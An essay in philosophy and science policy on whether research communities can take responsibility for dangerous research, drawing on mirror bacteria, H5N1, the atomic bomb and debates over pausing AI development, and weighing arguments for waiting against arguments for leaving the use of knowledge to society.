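# Are scientific and technical communities ready to bear responsibility for dangerous research, and what would make them so?

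## What it means for a research community to bear responsibility

Some research can severely harm people who had no part in it. Since at least the first atomic bombs, scientists, philosophers and governments have argued about who should answer for such research and whether anyone should do it at all. In a recent case from synthetic biology, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped eventually to start up a mirror cell, whose molecules are mirror images of the ones all known life uses (Dillon, *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). Five years later, 38 researchers called in the journal *Science* for a halt to making mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Four members of the 2019 team were among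 the 38, according to the author list on the J. Craig Venter Institute's page *Risks of mirror bacteria*.

### Dangerous research and dual-use research

Dangerous research is research whose conduct, results or products could severely harm people who did not choose to take part. Harm from the conduct of research is mostly accidental, as when a pathogen leaks or a laboratory worker catches it and carries it home. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Kate Adamala and the synthetic biologist John Glass roughly estimate that there are hundreds of possible releases from laboratories a year, with at least one or two detected infections.

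When research results cause harm, it is usually because someone other than the researchers misuses them. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, made variants of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets and so might also spread between humans. The main worry was that someone who read the papers would misuse the results.

A mirror bacterium would itself be dangerous. Mirror cells attracted Adamala and Glass because the cells would barely interact with ordinary molecules, which could allow experiments with less contamination and drugs that the body would not break down. The same property would hide mirror bacteria from the viruses that infect bacteria and from much of the human immune system. Better containment would make an escape less likely but would not make the organism any less dangerous, so researchers have to decide whether to build it at all.

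Dual-use research is done for legitimate ends but has results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. The term first referred to work with both military and civilian applications. In 2008 a US advisory board introduced a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for life-science work that one can reasonably expect to yield something open to intentional misuse, as *Balancing Innovation and Safety* recounts. This definition excludes accidents, so research can be dangerous without meeting it, and much dual-use research is not very dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) defines the moral difficulty more exactly in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He says a dual-use problem arises when a project will probably create or spread scientific knowledge that has both good and bad uses, and the risk of the bad uses is serious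 enough to make it unclear whether one may go ahead. Journal editors, funders and governments can face this problem as well as scientists.

Officials need a definition of dangerous research that they can enforce, and the current American one shows how hard that is to write. It covers gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Under the policy that the United States Government (2026) issued in July, such research counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to useful treatments, a changed range of hosts and the revival of an extinct agent; a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. A 2025 executive order used similar criteria, and according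 to *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, both researchers and the science policy office of the National Institutes of Health reportedly had difficulty applying them uniformly. Because the criteria depend on what research could cause, applying them requires knowing the particular microbe well enough to predict what a change will do to it, and the people with that knowledge are often those proposing the experiment.

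### Blame and care

Responsibility involves at least three elements, because someone is responsible for something to someone else, as Mieg (2022) explains in *The Responsibility of Science*. It can also concern the past or the future. People who ask who was responsible for a laboratory leak want to know who deserves the blame, whereas a university that makes a biosafety officer responsible for preventing leaks is giving that officer a duty to guard against future ones.

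Blame depends on care, because people usually deserve blame only if they did something wrong, and one way to do wrong is to neglect a responsibility they already had. *The Food Warden*, a study of synthetic biology, takes this connection from the philosophical literature. It also distinguishes a duty, which prescribes a specific action, from a responsibility, which prescribes an outcome. Kuhlau and colleagues, quoted in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, list duties for scientists in dual-use fields to withhold sensitive information, limit access to dangerous materials and report activities of concern. A scientist could perform all of these duties and the harm could still occur. If nobody can undo the harm, blame helps only beforehand, as a deterrent. Care then matters more than blame, and the dispute is over how much care scientists owe.

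### Role responsibility and general responsibility

In her influential paper *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) begins with general responsibility, the duty everyone has to consider the foreseeable harm their actions may cause. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk fails in this duty through recklessness, while someone who creates one without noticing, but should have noticed, fails through negligence. Suppose a landowner burns off brush in a dry summer and the fire spreads to the neighbours' land. The landowner is to blame whether they knew the danger and did not care, which is reckless, or never thought of it, which is negligent.

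What a person should have noticed depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. Heather Douglas suggests that this may be easier to settle for scientists than for most people, because they work in close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their work. Their colleagues can say what any competent member of the field would have noticed.

Scientists also have role responsibilities, which come with the job: to report data honestly, share important results, respond to valid criticism, review other people's papers and train their successors. Hardly anyone disputes these duties, which all serve the pursuit of knowledge, but people disagree about whether they displace scientists' general responsibilities. A role normally adds to a person's duties, as parenthood does, but occasionally it removes some. For example, a defence lawyer need not report a client's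 past crimes, although another citizen who learned of them should. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman claimed a similar exemption for science, arguing that understanding nature takes a person's full ability and allows no handicaps.

Heather Douglas rejects the claim for two reasons. Knowledge is valuable, but it does not outrank everything else; if it did, parents would hand over their children for chemical testing, since controlled tests on humans may be the only way to learn fully what a substance does to them. The other reason concerns who is in a position to exercise care. Scientists make consequential choices deep inside a project, when they adjust a method or interpret an odd result, and the published paper may not even show that there was a choice. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere,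 and concluded that it could not. It is hard to see who outside the project could have thought to ask. (The biologists' worries about recombinant DNA, which led to the Asilomar conference, serve as a second example.)

The last step in the argument is that scientists would lose autonomy by handing this responsibility to others. A lawyer can keep a client's secret because the legal system gives somebody else the task of uncovering crime. Nobody has a comparable role in science. To create one, society would have to appoint overseers who followed each project from beginning to end and could change its course at every decision, which would leave scientists little freedom to direct their own work. Scientists can share some of the responsibility, as they do with the boards that review experiments on human subjects, but the more they hand over, the more autonomy they lose. None of this implies that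 any particular research should stop, and Heather Douglas thinks there is rarely a good case for forbidding knowledge.

The argument seems right about who has the relevant knowledge, but it is weaker as a reason to trust what insiders do with it. Bethe was checking his own project's test, and one reassuring answer is little evidence of how often scientists ask the question, or whether they would stop if the answer were bad.

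One reply is that specialised agencies could judge the likely uses of research while scientists get on with the science. Thomas Douglas considers this the most promising way to excuse scientists from the task, since it would avoid duplicated effort and give the work to people with the right training. But he concludes that it excuses them only as long as the agencies do their part. In 2014 it was doubtful that they did, because ethics boards mostly examined how researchers treated their subjects and were not generally told to consider misuse of the findings.

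The 2026 American policy on dangerous gain-of-function research partly supports Heather Douglas's view, because it divides the work of oversight between scientists and the government. The lead researcher must first decide, and attest in writing, whether a proposal meets the policy's definition of such research. An independent body reviews borderline proposals and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. If a funded project may have turned into dangerous gain-of-function work, the researcher must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise the change can lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The government therefore makes much of the final judgement, but still relies on scientists to notice the danger. Scientists do lose some autonomy, but at a few checkpoints, so the original choice between full responsibility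 and no freedom looks too stark.

### The problem of many hands

A field full of conscientious scientists can still produce something that none of them chose to make, and mirror life could come about this way. Chemists are making longer strands of mirror nucleic acid and larger working mirror proteins, partly because these could become good medicines. Other laboratories are trying to build a working synthetic cell from ordinary molecules. In Think Global Health, one team of specialists says it knows of no scientist who now has mirror life as a goal, but that these separate advances could still make mirror bacteria possible within decades. Ordinary, well-intentioned work would probably lead there by default, according to a technical report cited in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

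The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) still holds individuals to account. He rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would also excuse the someone else, leaving nobody responsible for a thing that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, supposing no other sufficient act had been there to replace it. He also considers ignorance a poor excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen which drilling crew would skip which safety check, as long as the executive should have known that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to skip them.

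Even so, the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis is far greater than the mistakes of the individuals involved would account for. Blaming only the organisation is no better than blaming only individuals, because it makes all members equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson instead proposes giving named people the job of watching how the organisation works and changing it, or recommending changes, before it fails. These overseers have to be independent and know the organisation well. The two are hard to combine, because people tend to gain inside knowledge through friendships with insiders, which can make them less independent.

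Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) say it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short when people act jointly. In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The mirror chemists look more like the fragmented case, since each can answer for a protein or a strand of nucleic acid. That helps somewhat with assigning blame afterwards but does little to prevent the bacterium, because prevention needs someone whose job is to oversee the whole.

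This is why a community's responsibility is more than the sum of its members' individual responsibilities. Each researcher can correctly judge their own next step to be harmless, but seeing where the combined steps lead, and acting on it, takes arrangements that no individual can supply. A research field is also worse placed to do this than Thompson's organisations. An oil company has a board that can order a change, whereas a field is made up of journals, funders, learned societies and hundreds of laboratories in different countries, none of which is in charge of the rest.

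### What readiness consists of

A research community is ready to bear responsibility for dangerous research if it can notice a danger, agree on restraint, keep to it under pressure and answer to others for the outcome. These abilities are separate, and a community may have one without the next.

One member seeing a danger is not enough for a community to notice it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that their makers should think hard before starting. The 2019 grant provided for a bioethics panel and a study of the risks, but general alarm came only in 2024.

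Agreement means deciding what to stop, for how long, and what would justify starting again. The H5N1 researchers did this in January 2012, when they agreed to halt the most worrying experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, though any of them could have broken it at any time, as Thomas Douglas points out. A year-long pause among a small number of laboratories does not settle whether restraint holds when money, careers or a rival laboratory give researchers reasons to continue.

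Answering corresponds to the third place in Mieg's relation, "to someone else". Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that people who contribute to an outcome must also be made to explain themselves or face sanctions for it, because otherwise the incentives to act responsibly weaken. Scientists have at least accepted the principle of care on paper. In 2005, science academies from more than 60 countries endorsed a statement, reproduced in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, that individual good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. Such a statement does not settle who checks whether scientists follow it, or what happens to those who ignore it. Later sections test research communities on all four abilities.

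Disagreements about dangerous research are largely about which of these abilities scientists have and who should make up for the ones they lack. Some people want the research to stop until scientists, or the society that will use their results, are responsible enough to handle them. Others want it to continue because they think a scientist's job is to find things out and society should decide how to use the findings. Supporters of self-governance want scientists to make and enforce their own rules, since they understand the work best and can notice problems first. Supporters of public authority reply that the people who would be harmed should have the final say, through governments and laws that bind scientists whether or not they agree.

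## The case for waiting until society is responsible enough

Most people who want dangerous research to wait accept that knowledge is good. They object to the timing, because the power that comes with knowledge arrives before people are fit to hold it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Research adds to human power faster than people and institutions learn to use that power well.
2. Some misuse of that power, and some accidents with it, cannot be reversed.
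3. People and institutions can become more responsible if they have time.
4. So research that leads to such power should wait until they have.

The first premise alone would not justify a halt. Railways and cars killed many people before signals, brakes and driving licences caught up, and society withstood the losses while it learned. The second premise limits the conclusion to research where learning after the harm would be too late. The third explains why waiting would help, since a pause in which nobody improves would only postpone the disaster. The argument also assumes, often without its supporters saying so, that the people they ask to wait will do so, because if only the cautious stop, others will continue the research.

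### From radium to a ten-year holiday

Pierre Curie (1905) ended his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, with the dangers of radium. Someone who carries a small glass ampoule of radium salt in a pocket for a few hours feels nothing, but about 15 days later the skin reddens and then a sore forms that hardly heals. Longer exposure could paralyse or kill. Curie added that radium might be very dangerous in criminal hands, so one could ask whether mankind was "ready to profit" from the secrets of nature. The translation in Marie Curie's *Pierre Curie* (1923) has "sufficiently mature" in place of "ready", and people making this argument have compared society to a person growing up ever since.

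Alfred Nobel's explosives had made wonderful work possible, and the "great criminals" who lead peoples into war had also used them, but Curie agreed with Nobel that new discoveries would do more good than harm overall. That is a fair reason to continue research when the harms are limited and the benefits can make up for them, but it does not account for a single harm so large that no later benefit could follow.

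In September 1927, while the British Association for the Advancement of Science was meeting in Leeds, the Bishop of Ripon, Dr Burroughs, proposed a pause in research in a sermon at the parish church. *Bishop's Hint to Scientists* (1927) reports that he suggested, "at the risk of being lynched", that human happiness outside science would not necessarily suffer if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years. The energy spent there could go into "recovering the lost art of getting on together". He exempted physiological research, as The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) noted, and so spared the science closest to medicine. The bishop added to Curie's question a length for the wait and a use for the time, but he did not say what should happen if people were getting on no better after ten years.

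The scientists' replies mostly failed to address the bishop's claim that people could not safely handle the powers science was giving them. Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president, had just defended Darwin's account of human descent in his address and took the sermon as a "bitter attack" on it, although The Spectator pointed out that the sermon did not mention Darwinism. The Auckland Sun's *No Rest* (1927) quotes Keith as answering that "we cannot rest. Nothing can rest." TIME's *At Leeds* (1927) reports that the physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who was alarmed by trains going 40 miles an hour. Lodge had a point about false alarms, and Keith may have been right that science would not stop, but neither argued that people could handle its powers safely. The Spectator thought the holiday impractical but the idea behind it "highly respectable".

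Later events give some support to each side. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and nuclear fission at the end of 1938, so a ten-year closure might well have kept the atomic bomb out of the Second World War. But the same ten years brought the Depression and Hitler, and by 1937 nations were getting on worse than before. The bishop could reply that nobody had taken the holiday or moved any effort to the other task. Still, the decade gives little support to the idea that time alone makes people more responsible.

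Five years after the sermon, Sir Alfred Ewing, an engineer and the Association's president in 1932, raised the same worry from inside the profession. *Nature* printed his address with its leading article, *The Contribution of Science to the Future* (1932). Ewing said of the engineers' gifts that "Man was ethically unprepared for so great a bounty," and that morals evolved too slowly to catch up soon. He also thought it fortunate that most of the atom's energy is locked away, because anyone who learned to release it would "invite dissolution", in the words *Nature's Marvels* reported from York. Yet Ewing did not ask anyone to stop. He said that going back was impossible and that he could not tell where to look for a remedy.

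Ewing was confident about one technology, electrical communication, which he called an unqualified blessing "which even the folly of nations cannot pervert". Within a year the Nazi government had made radio one of its main propaganda tools. If a thoughtful engineer could misjudge his own field so badly, it is not obvious who could decide which research should wait.

The next president, the biochemist Sir Frederick Gowland Hopkins, answered Ewing in 1933. He accepted that society had to adjust, but proposed that it prepare while research continued. The Post's *Not Pessimistic* (1933) reports that he wanted machines to go on replacing human labour, and that he imagined a non-political "House" of the country's best intellects, including scientists, which would think beyond immediate problems.

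### Grothendieck and Jonas

Alexandre Grothendieck, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, blamed the way scientists lived and worked, rather than human nature in general as the bishop had. The introduction to the French text, *Allons-nous continuer la recherche scientifique ?*, recounts that he had resigned from his institute because it took military money and had founded a group called Survivre to work on threats to human survival. In January 1972 he told an audience at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that he had given up research. Grothendieck (1972), in *Will we continue scientific research?*, said that none of the great threats to human survival would exist in its current form if science had stayed where it was in 1900.

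Grothendieck had been asking colleagues what research was for. Most could say only that they enjoyed it or that it paid their wages, and many experienced it as servitude, a race to produce papers whose content hardly mattered. Researchers who see their work this way are unlikely to ask where it leads. His group at first hoped that spreading scientific knowledge would help, but they gave up this idea and concluded that the solution would have to come from "a change of civilization", starting with how people treated their families and colleagues.

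Grothendieck wanted a different science, not a pause after which the same research would resume. Everyone would take part, in fields and gardens and at the bedside, and the work would answer to people's needs. He also refused to plan the change. When someone in the audience asked what he would do if a fairy gave him the power to persuade everyone, he said he would decline it, because there is only one Earth and nobody can repeat the experiment to see which policy works. His answer expresses the second premise well but weakens the third. If nobody can predict or direct how a civilisation changes, nobody can promise that it will change in the right direction during a pause. Grothendieck also expected industrial civilisation to disappear within one or two generations, and more than fifty years later it has not.

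The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the argument a rule for acting when the consequences are uncertain. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, observes that older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because people's actions didn't reach much further. Technology now affects people who do not yet exist, but our ability to foresee its effects has not kept up. Jonas argues that we should act only in ways compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. When forecasts about a technology conflict and the stakes are this high, he says, we should therefore give more weight to the worse forecast.

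Jonas had two main reasons. The first was that evolution moves in small steps and can tolerate many mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps and gathers a momentum that makes correction hard. The second was that people may gamble with their own fortunes but not with the existence of humanity, because it is not theirs to stake and some of those affected cannot agree to the bet. He made an exception for a gamble taken to avert a supreme evil, but not for one taken merely to make life better.

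Under the rule, supporters of waiting no longer need to prove that disaster is likely, only that it is a serious possibility. But one can forecast disaster for almost any course, including a halt. Stopping research on viruses, for example, might leave the world without a vaccine in the next pandemic. Where both options carry a risk of catastrophe, the worse forecast no longer determines which to choose, so one has to compare probabilities and the losses from delay.

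### Relinquishment

By 2000 the worry had moved from states to individuals. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, compared nuclear weapons with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large installations, while the newer technologies might need only knowledge, and their products could copy themselves. A small group could therefore do what once took a government. Joy rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

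Joy thought all this would be less troubling if people had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. He quoted Churchill's joke that Americans do the right thing after examining every alternative, but warned that with these technologies, waiting that long might be too late. He added that this time no war excused the haste, which came only from habit, desire, the economic system and a "competitive need to know".

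Unlike the bishop, Joy could point to a precedent. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, because weapons that were hard to create would then be easy to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The American decision shows that a powerful state can choose restraint out of self-interest, without first becoming wise in general. It is much weaker evidence that restraint spreads, since the Soviet Union signed the convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Joy recognised that relinquishment would need verification on an unprecedented scale, including in commercial laboratories, and that scientists and engineers would need to take an oath and have the courage to report colleagues. He thought the problem difficult but solvable.

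### Improving minds before morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu took the talk of moral immaturity literally. In their 2008 paper, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, they argue that it would be dangerous to improve people's memory and reasoning with drugs, implants or genetic changes before improving their morals.

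The argument begins with the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people on the way to work, but hardly anyone gets a daily chance to save that many. Science increases both powers, but no benefit could match the largest possible harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to cause harm on that scale, and only a few of them need to be willing. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the growth of knowledge and increase the number of people who could use it. Persson and Savulescu think the central moral dispositions are altruism and a sense of justice, which evolved in small groups. These have changed little, and they think centuries of moral teaching have improved them far less than science has improved weapons. Cognitive enhancement would therefore raise the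 risk of catastrophe if it came before moral improvement.

Because these dispositions have a partly biological basis, the two philosophers hope that medicine might one day strengthen them alongside education. They admit that effective treatments are probably distant, and they count this as a reason against cognitive enhancement for the foreseeable future. They also see reasons in its favour, do not decide which side is stronger, and do not call for a ban. They conclude that if research on cognitive enhancement continues, research on moral enhancement must accompany it. Their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, extends the argument from the malicious few to ordinary people, who care most about those near them and the near future, and feel little responsibility for harms that millions cause together, such as climate change.

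John Harris, a philosopher who favours enhancement, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that a treatment acting directly on people's emotions could take away their freedom to do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help. He also denied that cognition and morality can be separated so neatly, because much wrongdoing, including racism, rests on false beliefs, for which reasoning and education are the best remedies. On this view, making people think better is already a form of moral enhancement, and holding it back would also slow the science needed against disease and other threats.

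Persson and Savulescu answered that someone too kind to consider cruelty is no less free than anyone else, and that a treatment could make more people like that. This seems right, though it would not apply to a treatment that only blocked certain choices. Harris's second point is stronger against ignorant wrongdoing than against malice, which worried Persson and Savulescu most, because a clear-headed person can still be malicious.

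Moral enhancement, the remedy Persson and Savulescu propose, has a further problem when many people can cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each person able to cause one has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent. With 10 million, it is over 99.99 per cent, and halving everyone's chance through moral enhancement would still leave it above 99 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that once the means of destruction are widespread, improving character helps very little unless it is almost perfect and reaches almost everyone. Limiting the number of people with the means works far better. The argument therefore supports restricting dangerous knowledge better than it supports moral enhancement. The remedy is also circular, as Persson and Savulescu acknowledge, because the people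 who would have to use the treatments wisely are the ones who need them.

### The same argument about AI

Some people who help build or fund AI have made this argument themselves. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group studying the risks of advanced AI, compared letting present-day humans wield self-improving AI to putting a two-year-old in the driver's seat of a backhoe. In MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014), he wished "we had more time to grow up first". He based his pessimism on ordinary failures, such as countries not copying each other's successful organ donation policies even when everyone involved agrees that they should. But he did not expect AI development to wait, because the first to build such a system might gain the greatest first-mover advantage in history. He concluded that society should start work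 on AI safety earlier, and spend more on it, than it does for problems it is naturally better at solving. At the time, he counted fewer than five full-time researchers working on AI safety.

Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) is more specific about what is missing. Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built AI that powerful soon and with current methods. The gaps he named were mostly technical. Companies could not reliably protect their models from theft, and the science of making AI systems do what people intend was at a very early stage. If everyone shared his views, he would have wanted an immediate global pause on larger models, the chips to train them and research to make training more efficient. The pause would lift when developers could show how to go a little further with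 negligible risk of catastrophe, then resume after that advance, and this cycle might continue for decades.

Not everyone shared Karnofsky's views, and he was much less sure about a partial pause, because research might move to other countries, or the most worried people might stop while the least worried continued. A ban on large training runs could also let better chips and methods accumulate, leading to a burst of progress when the ban ended. He thought an American law against training models beyond the current frontier would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, but that an executive order the next president would overturn would be bad. He backed policies under which companies commit in advance to pause if their models become dangerous and their protections are not good enough, though he considered regulation necessary too. He disclosed that he was married to the president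 of Anthropic, an AI company, and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's chief executive takes the premise and rejects the conclusion. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, opens by calling it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions have the maturity to wield the power that AI is about to give them. Amodei read Joy's essay when it came out and says it affected him profoundly, but he thinks broad relinquishment is the wrong answer. Stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable" in his view. The recipe is simple enough that other companies would soon follow it, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going. He proposes instead to deny those states advanced chips, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could spend on building more carefully.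 (Amodei has since called for a slower pace, though not for a general pause.)

### How one premise leads to opposite conclusions

Karnofsky and Amodei agree that the world is unready. In Karnofsky's ideal case everyone waits, so he compares building now with building later and more safely. Amodei, however, assumes that someone will build regardless, so he compares a careful developer with a careless one.

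Whether a careful developer should wait depends heavily on how likely everyone else is to follow. Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if a careful developer leads, *b* the higher risk if a careless one does, and *c* the lower risk if everybody waits first. Let *q* be the probability that a careful developer's decision to wait leads everyone else to wait too. Waiting then carries a risk of *qc* + (1 − *q*)*b*, which is lower than *a* only if *q* is greater than (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*). If the three risks are 20, 30 and 5 per cent, the careful developer should wait if the chance that everyone else follows is above 40 per cent. Two people who agree on all three risks could still disagree about waiting if one puts that chance at 50 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

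The same formula shows that the case for careful building depends on how much care reduces the risk. If care lowers the risk only from 30 per cent to 28, waiting is better whenever the chance of universal restraint is above 8 per cent. A developer who chooses to build therefore needs good evidence that its care makes a large difference, but the developer usually judges that evidence itself, with a great deal of money at stake. Developers' choices also affect the chance of restraint. Each company that builds because the others will gives the others the same reason to build, which makes universal restraint less likely.

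### Whether responsibility grows during a wait

The third premise is the weakest, because much of the evidence suggests that people learn to handle a power by using it. *Nature*'s leading article of 1932 made this case against Ewing's gloomy address. It admitted that industry in 1831 applied discoveries with indifference to the people they affected, but argued that ethical standards rose over the next hundred years "wherever science has influenced its activities". The article credited the scientific spirit, yet its own account of the change begins with Lord Shaftesbury's campaign for the Factory Acts, which was a political response to what the mills had done. Under either explanation, standards improved while the machines were already in use.

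Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) make a recent version of this objection in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, replying directly to Grothendieck. They apply his question about whether to continue research to AI systems that can do parts of a scientist's job, and they want to develop such systems inside institutions redesigned for accountability and for preventing misuse. They argue that traffic codes, driving licences and drug regulation were part of how cars and medicines developed, and made them usable at scale. People probably needed some experience of traffic before they could write a good traffic code.

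But drivers could crash many times while the code improved. Muehlhauser points out that people usually get something right after dozens or hundreds of failures, and that with self-improving AI they may have only a few chances. If people can learn only by practice, and the first serious failure is final, neither waiting nor going ahead will make them ready. The objection then counts against building such AI at least as much as against the pause.

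Muehlhauser also wonders whether necessity makes competence jump when capability does. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test, since humanity has had them for eighty years without an all-out nuclear war. Joy looked at the same history and thought that people had done badly. A single case offers little assurance about the next technology, and this one is subject to survivorship bias, because if it had ended in catastrophe, there might be few people left to count it as a failure.

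Researchers can use a wait to study a danger without practising on the dangerous thing itself. Karnofsky argued that they could already learn a huge amount from the AI models of 2023 without making stronger ones. Biologists worked out the danger of mirror bacteria before anybody could make one, and their study achieved much more than the mere passage of three decades since the first printed warning. The third premise is strongest in a narrower form, that responsibility grows during a wait if particular people spend the time on particular gaps. The bishop partly recognised this when he asked for the laboratories' energy to go elsewhere, though "getting on together" is not a task anyone can finish.

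### Who has to mature

Supporters of waiting often say "we" or "mankind" and leave open whose responsibility has to grow. The answer depends on who could do the harm. When only a handful of laboratories can make a dangerous virus, it may be enough for their researchers and funders to become more responsible. Curie's "great criminals" who lead peoples into war are rulers, and more conscientious chemists would not have restrained them. Joy feared technologies that anyone might use. Those seem to require everyone to become more responsible, and judging by the arithmetic above, no realistic improvement in character would be enough.

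Amodei argues that the people able to make a plague are now mostly trained scientists with careers to lose, while those who would like to make one mostly lack the skill. An AI system that guided them through each step would remove that protection. Waiting for every disturbed person to become responsible is hopeless, but a government can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that no federal rule required them to screen for it. Requiring screening would take a competent legislature and an inspector, which is much easier than changing human nature. It is also the sort of obvious measure Muehlhauser had in mind when he complained that governments fail to adopt policies nobody opposes.

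## The case for continuing research and leaving its use to society

Anyone who asks scientists to wait until society is ready is also asking them to judge when it is ready. Many scientists reply that nobody appointed them to make that judgment. They think scientists should find out how the world works and publish it, and that citizens and governments should answer for what they do with the knowledge.

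The biologist Lewis Wolpert defended this view for years. Wolpert (2005), in *The Medawar Lecture 1998 Is science dangerous?*, held that reliable scientific knowledge is value-free and that scientists are not responsible for its technological applications. But he also wrote, in a 2002 essay for the Nobel Prize website, that scientists share every citizen's duty to be honest and do no harm, and have an additional duty to make their work and its possible applications public.

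Thomas Douglas separates two claims that people often defend together. "Scientific isolationism" is the view that scientists may choose their projects without weighing how others will use the results. "Scientific libertarianism" is the view that the state should leave them free to choose. A scientist can accept only the first, ignoring how her work will be used but agreeing that parliament may ban it. Isolationism alone is easier to defend, because the state can still control the danger. The philosopher Stephen Stich called the demand for unqualified freedom of inquiry one of "three bad arguments" in the dispute over recombinant DNA.

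### No special right to decide

In early July 1945, about two weeks before the first atomic test, the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleague Edward Teller to support a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Teller declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He would quit if Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, but he would hardly start protesting. He argued that the "accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" did not entitle the scientists to a voice in its use. He believed that responsibility belonged to "the people as a whole", and that the only way to pass it to them was to make the facts known.

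J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, famously said in a 1947 lecture that physicists "have known sin". But in the same lecture, printed as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he said that a scientist's true responsibility is to the integrity and vigour of science. Studying physics, he said, "does not make philosopher-kings". He thought that taking responsibility for the results of one's work had never achieved much, and that at worst it gave scientists an excuse to meddle in fields they knew nothing about.

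Wolpert's main reason is stronger. He argues that experts should not make ethical decisions for the public on their own, because the public may not share their ethical beliefs. Even wise and well-informed experts would have no mandate to do so.

Teller's letter fits the principle awkwardly. In July 1945 the public did not know that the bomb existed, so his silence left the decision to the president and a few advisers. Wolpert could accept this, because he thinks the decision belongs to elected representatives, but on Teller's account the public would get a say only after the first attack. Teller also disclaimed any right to a voice in how the bomb was used, yet he wrote that using it in combat might be the best way to convince everyone that the next war would be fatal.

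Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, compares the letter with the memoirs that Teller published more than fifty years later. By then Teller thought that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had also been right, because the scientists did not know enough about the political situation to have a valid opinion. He concluded that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and given President Truman the plan. Wellerstein points out that the project spent enormous effort on making the bombs deadlier and none on making a bloodless demonstration look realistic. Truman had the authority to choose, but only among options that somebody had worked out, and only the scientists could have worked out this one.

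### Whether knowledge is separate from its use

Wolpert says that ethics enters only when someone applies science to make a product. He argues that facts about nature are neither good nor bad, and that nobody can predict what researchers will discover or how others could apply it. His example is cloning. In the 1960s biologists wanted to know whether genes are lost or permanently switched off as a frog embryo develops, so they put nuclei from older cells into eggs whose own nuclei they had removed. Some of the eggs developed, which answered the question, and the resulting frog was only incidentally a clone. A senior life scientist quoted in *I am Primarily Paid for Publishing…* goes further, saying that consequences are so difficult to anticipate that "we have no reason to think about this".

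In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) recalls appearing with Bertrand Russell on the BBC's *Brains Trust* in January 1945. Someone asked about the technical uses of relativity, and neither of them could think of any. Thousands of people in New Mexico were already building the atomic bomb, and the first one exploded six months later. The story shows that clever outsiders could not foresee the application, which supports Heather Douglas's point about insiders more than it supports Wolpert.

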